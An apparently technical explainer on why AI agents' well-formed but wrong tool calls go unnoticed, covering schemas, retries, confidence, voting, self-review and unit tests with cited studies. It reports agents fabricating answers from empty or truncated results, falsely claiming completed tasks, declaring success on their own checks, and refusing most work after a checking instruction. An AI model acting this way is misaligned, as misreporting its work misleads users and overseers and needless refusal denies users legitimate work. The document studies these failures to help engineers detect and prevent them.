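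Li automated the comparison with SilentProbe, which sends a basic call, the same call with a valid filter added, and the same call with a plausible variant of that filter. If the last call returns the same result as the first, the service has ignored the variant. The study scored 219 variants across 27 vendors. Where the schema contained a machine-readable rule, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 variants that the service couldn't interpret produced an error. Where only the written description contained the rule, 44 of 61 such variants failed silently.

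The researchers reached every vendor through Monid, a gateway they are affiliated with, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. The results therefore show that a validator can enforce a rule only if software can read it, not that vendors with better schemas handle bad values better. Machine-readable rules are uncommon. Of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions, 15.2% had one of any kind and 7.5% had a list of allowed values.

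Li then tested twelve models on a department filter that accepts 18 terms but whose description gives only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't accept. A further test followed the agents through to their final answers, and 94 runs ended on an empty result. In 41% of those, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. In eleven of the 94, the agent tried another value first but didn't find the right one.

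### Reading the result

Information can also disappear on its way back to the agent. Singh and colleagues looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. They had a language model compare each database's website, API and documentation with ToolUniverse's adapter for it and list suspected failures. An agent then ran several queries to test each suspected failure. Two researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed failures in 91 of them (46%).

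Singh and colleagues traced 52 failures to the API and 25 to the wrapper. For example, searches of EMDB, an archive with more than 61,000 entries, return at most 1,000 rows. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, omits the scores that indicate a genome's quality. In seven of the databases, more than half of the test cases failed, and the highest failure rate was 75%. They warn that these rates don't indicate how often ordinary queries go wrong, because each test targeted a suspected failure.

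The agent itself caused the failure less often, but it did misread some complete results. It took a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, for a raw count. The documentation defines the score as −10 log₁₀(*q*), where a smaller *q* means that the finding is less likely to be a false positive. Scores of 500 and 250 therefore correspond to *q* values of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻²⁵, which differ by a factor of 10²⁵. An agent that reads these scores as counts would call the first finding twice as large as the second.

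An agent can also turn an earlier error into a wrong answer by misreading the result. In a case from *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked a factory's agent about quality problems at a bonding station. The agent queried the data with a plausible identifier it had invented. The query returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later test with free-text parameters, the model made up 43% of the identifiers across 72 tool calls.

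### Who is at fault

Li argues that when a service silently misinterprets a reasonable call, the model has done nothing wrong. This seems right about the call itself, since a model that has never seen the vocabulary can't know that the service rejects `engineering`, and the failures didn't depend on the model's family, size or price. The argument is weaker for how the model handles the result. One model answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies", which is plainly false. The service's publisher is responsible for returning a misleading count of zero, but the agent should have doubted it.

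For lookups, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what any agent can do. Suppose one database contains a single customer who fits the request and another contains two, but the lookup returns one record either way. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts in each case before asking the user anything. Then

|*P*₁ − *P*₂| ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how differently the two databases appear to the agent. If they look identical, *d* is zero and the agent acts equally often in both. A more cautious prompt lowers both probabilities together, so it prevents wrong actions only by preventing right ones as well.

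Their experiments separate the agent's share of the fault from the interface's. In 16 tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation, two records fitted the request and the agent had no way to know which one the user meant. 36 older agents went ahead in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, and in 54% when it showed one record and a count of two, even though most reported the count correctly when asked directly.

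In that second case, the agents had the evidence and were at fault, so changing the agent helped. A line in the prompt limiting the agent to what the user had authorised cut the rate to 9%. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, opened the second record every time and never went ahead. But a better model can't make up for evidence that is missing from the tool's output. When the search showed one record with no count, the same three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

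A team that blames the model for such errors will rewrite the prompt or wait for the next release, when it needs to change the lookup. Zhao and colleagues compared four lookups in the shop benchmark, with users who knew their own street. The figures below average over both orders of the two customers:

| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
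|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Hiding part of the street backfired because agents read out the visible part when they asked users to choose. The zeros in the last row follow from the design, since a truthful user's street never unlocks the other account. The useful finding is that completion stayed at 66.0%, the level the agents reached with only one such customer. But anyone who knows the street can pass the check, so the shop would still need to verify the user's identity.

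### What better schemas can repair

Schemas work best against the failures in SilentProbe's four calls. This illustrative schema, with a shortened list of job levels, would let a validator reject both bad calls:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "seniority": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["manager", "director", "vp"]
    },
    "employees_range": {
      "type": "string",
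      "pattern": "^[0-9]+,[0-9]+$"
    }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` list excludes `vice_president`, and the `pattern` excludes a range with a hyphen. The last line excludes any parameter the schema doesn't declare, such as a misspelled `employee_range`. Services often lack that last protection. When Li sent an undeclared parameter to five of them, four ignored it and returned normal results.

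Adding a list of allowed values to the department filter cut failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The list guides what the model writes and lets a validator catch most of the remaining errors. It also makes error messages more useful. All 113 of the gateway's rejections included the faulty parameter and its legal values, whereas all 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

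An incomplete list of accepted values can lead a model to choose one that is valid but wrong. One car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", though it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for those, models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got plausible results for the wrong cars. Li calls this a semantic downgrade. Listing every accepted value eliminated the error. If the service had no certified pre-owned category, though, even a complete list would lead the model to make the same substitution unless the list included a "none of these" option.

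A list of allowed values catches an input error only when the error produces an impossible value. CrimeRadar's false report of a shooting in Columbia, Missouri, mentioned a "Genevieve County", which doesn't exist in the state, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*. A list of counties would have caught that name, but a list of incident types would not have caught the false shooting, because shootings have to be on it.

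The same limit applies to the choice of tool and to most arguments. Any sensible schema would accept a call to create an incident, even when that is the wrong action, and a list of every customer identifier would include both people with the same name. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, the most common semantic error was choosing the wrong value from a list of allowed ones. Requiring more fields could make agents guess more, since the agent that chose Apple was filling in a value it needed. A schema for the agent's call also doesn't check what an adapter does afterwards, and scrolls of 200 and 500 pixels are both valid.

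Schemas for results could require a unit for every score and a flag for partial data. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol has no standard field for marking a tool's result as partial. Whether such a flag helps depends on the model. A note that other records might match barely affected the older agents, but with it the three newer models proceeded in only 3% to 14% of runs. They proceeded just as rarely when only one record matched, because they couldn't determine from the note, as they could from a count or a full list, whether there were others.

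## Why retrying does not help when nothing signals an error

When a request fails, networked software usually sends it again. This simple defence does nothing about a well-formed wrong action, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. A retry needs a trigger.
2. The usual trigger is an error, such as a timeout, a failing status code or `isError` set to true.
3. A well-formed wrong action raises no error.

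No retry takes place when nothing signals an error. The alert service reported that it had reached 18,412 phones in Northfield, so the harness did not send anything again.

This shows only that the retry won't happen. Retrying might still help if an engineer chose a different trigger, such as low confidence, or repeated every step without one. Researchers have tested both ideas.

### Accepting bad data the first time

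Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do after a tool goes wrong. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and deliberately introduced a fault into one tool call per run. Four agents worked through 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs and gave no result or admitted failure in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the study calls fabrication.

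One might guess that agents fabricate after several failed retries, under pressure to produce something. The runs point the other way. For faults that persist, the outcomes varied with how often the agent retried a visibly failing call:

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
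| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The top row includes the silent faults, where the tool returned truncated or corrupted data as a success and the agent saw no failure to retry, so this doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Kaynar and colleagues therefore counted the silent faults separately. In 554 of 609 such runs (91%), the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of the 554 ended in fabrication. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

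The researchers call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and then builds on it. To check that the data itself was responsible, they kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable.

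These results support the premise that silent faults don't prompt a retry. Retrying would not have helped here, because every call returned a truncated file. The agent needed a different way to get the data.

### Repeating every call

Dip and colleagues compared SilentGuard, their system for checking tool results against invariants, with two kinds of retry that don't wait for an error. Blind retry sends every call twice and gives the agent only the second response, while re-query shows the agent both. On counting tasks where a silent fault affected every call, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with no protection, 74.4% with blind retry and 74.9% with re-query. With re-query, seeing the same wrong number twice gave the agents no reason to doubt it. Blind retry also made almost no difference on nine real public APIs when the documentation contained a misnamed filter (89.5%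 wrong with blind retry, 89.8% without).

It did much better on faults that go away. ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows, includes silent faults that affect only the first call to a tool. Dip and colleagues added a version that lasts for two calls. The figures are the share of tasks completed:

| Duration of the fault | No repeat | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First call | 39.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
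| First two calls | 32.5% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Every call | 25.6% | 27.0% | 24.4% |

Blind retry beat the researchers' own system, SilentGuard, on the short faults, contrary to their predictions. SilentGuard repeats a call only when a check fails, so it misses short faults that its checks don't detect. Blind retry repeats every call, so it doesn't depend on detecting the fault.

Retrying therefore works when the cause of the failure may disappear between attempts, as when a server is busy. *Your Retry Logic Is Teaching the Agent the Wrong Lesson*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, calls such failures transient, and calls a failure deterministic if the same call will always fail the same way. The missing exercise announcement in the Northfield transcript is not a transient problem, because the transcript will still lack it a second later.

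The post adds that an agent framework may retry by running the model again, which can produce a different call, whereas ordinary software resends an identical request. Suppose an agent gets a call right one time in four and the tool rejects all its mistakes. With three retries, the chance of success is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The log then shows a success, which hides how often the agent is wrong.

Retries make valid but wrong actions more common when the tool rejects only some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose that 25% of the agent's calls are right, 15% are valid but wrong, and the tool rejects the other 60%. Without retries, 15% of steps end in a valid but wrong action. With up to three retries, each with the same odds, the loop stops at the first call the tool accepts. Right actions then rise to 54% of steps, and valid but wrong ones to 33%. The retries turn visible errors into accepted calls,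 with the same ratio of right to wrong as before.

tianpan.co recommends showing the agent the error, so that its next attempt is an informed correction, and recording how many attempts each step took. Both are sensible for calls that the tool rejects, but neither gives the agent any information about a wrong call that the tool accepts.

### Low confidence as the trigger

If an agent's confidence were lower when its actions were wrong, low confidence could trigger a retry. Engineers commonly measure a model's confidence in three ways: they ask it for the probability that it is right (stated confidence), read the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote, or run it several times on the same input and measure how often the answers agree.

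A retry trigger has to separate successes from failures. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Calibration instead measures whether confidence matches the success rate, for example whether 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence succeed. An engineer can correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't separate successes from failures that received the same score.

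Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both on 100 difficult software tasks. After an agent had written a patch, a second agent running the same model examined it and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
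| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their confidence estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. On the failed tasks, 72% of the estimates were 70% or higher, so a harness that retried whenever confidence fell below 70% would not have retried most of the failures. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures may be out of date.

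Asking the agents for their confidence during the task didn't give a better trigger for retrying. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by similar amounts whether or not the run went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and a trigger based on that drop would fire on almost all of its runs.

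Agents also express confidence unprompted. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, quotes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. The agent made such statements after changing code or launching a job, before it had measured anything.

Token probabilities take less extra computation to obtain, since the model already produces them. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested them on three small open coding models and three kinds of task. Their AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. A classifier that used the model's internal activations from the moments when the model chose actions did better, at 0.65 to 0.84. The classifier is accurate enough to help decide which runs to review, but it requires access to the model's internals and past runs with known outcomes.

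Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher probability for the answer's tokens predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but an error with reasoning on. A probability threshold chosen in one mode to decide which answers to retry would therefore select the wrong ones in the other.

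Agreement between samples is also limited as a sign of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that sampled each model 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. In a smaller check on newer models, 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on the model.

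Repeated runs sometimes agree because of the way a question is laid out. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, though with only 48 questions both figures are imprecise. The order of records in Zhao and colleagues' customer lookups could have a similar effect, since runs that all receive the wrong customer's record are likely to agree on the wrong account.

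Even a perfectly calibrated agent would have trouble in Northfield. Suppose that 95 of every 100 transcripts like the one it received come from real fires, and five come from drills whose announcement is missing. The agent should be 95% confident of a real fire each time, so it will be wrong about all five drills. No confidence threshold can separate the drills from the real fires, because they all get the same score.

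Evidence from outside an agent can lower its confidence when a result is suspect. When Dip and colleagues' harness warned agents that a count had failed a check, the agents' average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on runs without a fault. But they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. A low confidence score helps only if something acts on it, and asking the dispatcher is often better than retrying.

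### Several runs and a vote

A harness can also ask for several proposed calls and execute only the most common one. If the runs err independently, this works very well. With an error rate of 10%, a majority of three is wrong when two or three runs are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Taking the majority answer from three runs cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, counting any two wrong runs as a wrong majority. Nine runs would cut it to about 0.09%.

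Now suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points come from a cause that all runs share, such as a transcript without its exercise announcement. In those 8% of cases, every run is wrong. In the other 92%, each run errs with probability 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, and a majority of three is wrong about 0.14% of the time. The total is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.081

so the vote cuts the error rate only from 10% to 8.1%. More runs can't bring it below 8%.

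*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this model. A shared failure occurs with probability *q*. Each voter errs with probability *r* during a shared failure and *p* otherwise. For three voters, the probability of a wrong majority is

(1 − *q*)*M*(*p*) + *qM*(*r*), where *M*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

The Northfield example sets *r* to 1. If *r* is lower but still above one half, voting makes a wrong answer more likely during a shared failure. With *r* at 0.8, a single run is wrong 80% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong 89.6% of the time.

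Real models show the same effect. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another, according to Althoubi's summary. A single run sometimes reaches the right answer by luck, and voting removes that chance. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a smaller loss on questions about videos, where a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.38, compared with 78.54 for a single call. At least two of the three runs often misread the video in the same way.

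Retrying with a different model should help if the models make different errors, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second benchmark, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

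The cost shows up in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. By the usual formula, 30 such estimates are worth

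30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65

independent ones.

Shared errors are less common when there are many possible wrong answers, as there are for a tool call with several arguments. The most relevant test is therefore in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where models planned disaster-response workflows from 26 tools. A single plan from the open model Qwen3.5-9B was correct on 107 of 183 tasks. Voting over four or more plans raised this to between 124 and 129, where it levelled off, although 159 tasks had at least one correct plan among all 34.

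Across all their tests, Chen and colleagues found that a correct plan lost the vote on 10% to 19% of tasks. Checking the plans against the tools' interfaces didn't solve the problem, because the winning plans were well formed. In one kind of error, a plan sent the wrong image to a landslide-mapping tool, which accepts any image. In 57 of the 60 losses the researchers examined, the winning plan used a wrong tool or passed along the wrong information.

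Better reasoning has mixed effects on voting. In all ten tests in Althoubi's comparison, turning on reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models err less often, which left fewer problems for a vote to decide, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving confident answers more weight did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

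Voting can catch slips that vary from run to run, such as a miscopied identifier. But if three agents read the same Northfield transcript and make the same mistake about the operating context, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's report copied three times. An agent that can also see the exercise calendar might be outvoted and still be right, so the harness should treat its objection as a reason to stop and ask.

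### Letting the agent review its work

Early results on self-review were discouraging. According to Kaynar and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that self-correction without outside feedback often made answers worse. Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer results depend heavily on what the model is asked to do in the review and what evidence it can use.

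In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, seeing the finished patch didn't help the reviewer predict whether it would succeed. For all three models, estimates made before the patch was written separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences were within the margin of error. A reviewer may trust a patch too much because it looks plausible.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked somewhat better. For one failed patch to the Open Library website, the ordinary reviewer treated the change as a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Across all tasks, the instruction raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, though neither change was statistically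 significant. GPT-5.2-Codex gave lower estimates for good and bad patches alike.

A reviewer can also make results worse by rejecting correct work. Chen and colleagues gave a model the tools' specifications and asked it to check the plans that had won the vote. The model corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones.

Kaynar and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents catch some bad data by reasoning about it. When the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help on truncated data (38% before, 40% after). An agent can follow that instruction and still add up only half of a sales file, because every number it uses came from a tool.

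Adding a separate, stronger model as a monitor, together with code that compared the final answer with the tool outputs, raised correct answers overall from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication to 10.8%. On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Like an ordinary retry, the monitor started only after an error had appeared in the trace, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

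An agent's closing message is often an unreliable review of its own work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families. The agent claimed to have completed the job in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. The domains differ in other ways too, so the independent check may not explain the whole gap.

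Review improves most when the agent has a specific test to run. Dip and colleagues told agents how to check a filtered count with extra queries, and to say they couldn't determine the count if the check failed. With open models, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 56.2%. With three GPT-5.6 models, they fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused most of the work. Having the harness run the same check avoided that loss, so the problem was leaving the check to the agent.

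### Retries that act twice

Repeating a payment takes the money twice. In the ToolMaze tests, blind retry repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard. Blind retry does succeed on short faults, but these repeated actions are a good reason to limit it to calls that only read data, such as searches, where a repeat only takes a little more time.

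Ordinary retries can also repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose the Northfield warehouse is really on fire and the agent sends the right alert. The service delivers it, but the connection drops before the response arrives, so the harness gets a timeout. If it sends the alert again, residents receive two evacuation orders and may think there is a second fire. But the harness would get the same timeout if the request had been lost, and then residents would receive no order unless it retried.

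Restarting a whole task can also repeat steps that already succeeded. In tianpan.co's example, an agent emails a customer in its first step, and its second step times out. The framework restarts the run, and the customer gets a second email.

The usual protection is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, while sending a message is not. To make a message safe to retry, the harness attaches a unique key to the request:

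```json
{
  "event": "structure_fire",
  "area": "Northfield",
  "severity": "evacuate",
  "idempotency_key": "northfield-run-81-step-4"
}
```

The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without sending a new alert. The service must support this and record the key and the action together, so that a crash can't leave one recorded without the other.

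The harness should create the key, because the model might invent a new one when it runs again. The model might also change the arguments, for example by alerting one street instead of the whole district. tianpan.co therefore recommends saving the model's decision and replaying that exact call on a retry. If the model needs to make a new decision, the harness should first check what the earlier call did.

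An idempotency key prevents duplicates but doesn't check whether the original action was right. If the warehouse fire is only an exercise, the key prevents a second false evacuation order, but residents still receive the first. They then need a new message correcting it, as UC Davis's recipients did, and no retry would produce one.

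## Why unit tests stay green

Engineers also try to find errors before an agent goes into service, mostly with unit tests. A unit test runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expects. Testing tools usually show a pass in green. An agent can still send a false alert when every test is green, because unit tests cover the code around the agent's decision but not the decision itself.

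### A passing test for `send_alert`

This Python test covers the tool from the Northfield example:

```python
def test_evacuation_alert_reaches_district():
    alerts.network = FakeNetwork({"Northfield": 18412})

    result = alerts.send_alert("structure_fire", "Northfield", "evacuate")

    assert result["isError"] is False
    assert alerts.network.phones_reached == 18412
```

The first line of the test replaces the phone network with a mock, a stand-in that counts messages without delivering them. The test then sends an evacuation order and checks that the tool reported no error and sent a message to every phone in the district. The test is worth having because it would fail if a programmer broke the code that finds a district's phones.

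The test would also pass on the afternoon of the exercise. It makes the same call as the agent did, and the expected result, 18,412 phones, is what the town got. It can't show whether the agent should have made the call, because the test's author chose the call and the agent takes no part in the test. Tests of the harness tend to leave out the model as well. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and found that all of them extensively use mocks in place of the model and other outside components.

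### The oracle problem

Given an input, a tester has to distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of doing so is called the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give it a formal definition. A stimulus is anything that can change the observable behaviour of the software under test, and a response is anything a tester can observe about that behaviour. An oracle *D* accepts or rejects a sequence *a* of stimuli and responses. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that is always right. *D* is sound if

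*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

which means that it never accepts wrong behaviour. It is complete if the arrow also holds in the other direction, so that it never rejects right behaviour.

In the `send_alert` test, *a* consists of the call and the 18,412 messages that follow. The exercise doesn't change how `send_alert` behaves, so it isn't a stimulus and isn't part of *a*. *D* therefore gives the same verdict for an exercise and a real fire, as would any check without access to the state of the world. Adding more tests of `send_alert` won't change that.

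Without a full specification, testers often use weaker oracles. A regression test, for example, treats the previous version of the software as correct. If `send_alert` has always ignored exercises, a regression test will confirm that it still does. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that regression tests dominate in agent projects, while tests of multi-step tool use are much less systematic.

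An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task because it looks for behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as crashes. It can therefore miss wrong results from an agent that doesn't crash. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 bugs in four agent projects that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way. Crashes accounted for 71 of the bugs. In 108, the agent seemed to run normally but produced a wrong result with no warning. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex lost the record of its edits during compaction, made a fresh plan as if it had just started, and waited for the user. The bugs came from users' reports, so the count excludes silent errors that nobody noticed.

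### Test data that repeats a wrong assumption

Even a test with a clear expected result depends on the data its author prepares. If the author misunderstands how the software will run, the code and the test data can contain the same mistake.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes two cases from a personal-assistant agent. In one, a function searched three locations for a configuration file, but the installation process put the file in a fourth. The test data followed the same wrong layout, so the tests passed. In production, the function failed to find the file and ran without its filter for five days. In the other case, twelve tests passed on text with a heading style that the real program never produced. Users got three message windows instead of four.

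Mocks carry the same risk. The people-search service in Li's experiments ignored a company size written as `51-200`. An engineer who believed the service accepted hyphens might build a mock that accepts them too, and every test against that mock would pass. Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that passing a test with mocks guarantees success only if the mocks match the real software. They analysed changes that programmers and coding agents made to 2,168 repositories in 2025. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. More of the agents' tests therefore depend on mocks being right, though these figures don't show that the agents' mocks were wrong.

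### Wu's 22 silent incidents

Wu's assistant runs on a single Mac. It connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which send its owner summaries and analyses. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which enforce rules across the whole system, such as that the registered jobs must match the actual schedule. Over about eight weeks, from 9 April to 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated indicators stayed green:

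| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The production computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | An older command shell disabled a monitoring program's own alarm |
| The design made a false assumption | 4 | The function searched the wrong places for its file |
| Software hid an error or stripped out its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
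| A model turned stray text into false content | 4 | An error page became a report of a platform crisis |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody scheduled it |

The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour case began with a well-formed but wrong action. After dealing with an alert, the agent saved a "task complete" note in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file the system reserved for its own use. Any text in that file made the system instruct the model to answer with a fixed code when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages, so every message the owner sent got an empty reply. A unit test of the file-writing tool would have passed, because the tool wrote exactly what the agent requested.

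In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled programs access to it. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. Wu argues that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends less on the complexity of the code than on how far the fault is from anything that observes it. This fault was in the operating system's permissions, not in the code that unit tests check.

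A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures, while unit tests caught almost none. The figure for tests is low partly because Wu chose silent incidents, and a failure that a test caught in time never became one.

### How an error page became a platform crisis

The assistant has a nightly job that processes about 290 notes. A model first extracts the main points from batches of notes, and then a second model call looks for connections between them. One night a malformed character in some scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned status 400, which means the request was invalid.

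The first stage printed this error to standard output, which the next program reads as data, so that program saved the error messages as if they were points from the notes. The model in the second stage then had to find a theme in text such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), and the system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

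Unit tests would not have exposed this fault. One test could confirm that the first program prints its error message, and another that the second program saves whatever it receives. Both would pass, because the fault was in how the two programs worked together. Wu's most important fix was to add `>&2`, which sends the error message to a separate channel for diagnostics.

### What the audit found

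Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to test the governance checks against them. The checks that existed before each incident would not have fully caught any of the 15, though they gave partial early warning of two. The checks added afterwards would fully or largely block the same kind of failure in 13 cases (87%).

The zero is less surprising than it looks, because the study included only incidents that the existing checks had missed. The reasons for the misses are more informative. In 12 of the 15 cases, the failure involved something that no check had ever covered, so running the existing checks more often or more carefully would not have helped. The 87% is Wu's judgement of what the new checks would block, not a count based on failures that recurred after the checks were added.

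These figures come from one system with one human operator. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports, and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the code and incident reports, so outsiders can check the counts. The figures leave out failures that were still undetected when the study ended, so the longest may have gone undetected for more than 60 days.

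Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company made to its coding agent on 26 March 2026. The change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company fixed the bug on 10 April, after users complained. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a condition that is easy to leave out of a test.

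### Tests that agents write for their own work

A coding agent often writes both a program and the tests for it. If it has misunderstood the task, the tests can contain the same misunderstanding.

*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) analyses 3,600 attempts at 45 hard programming tasks. Park did the analysis for Turing, a company that sells AI training and evaluation data. The agents were responsible for 2,980 failures, and in 65.4% of these the agent ran its own checks, took them as passing and declared success. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones, so knowing that an agent ran a check leaves its odds of success practically unchanged.

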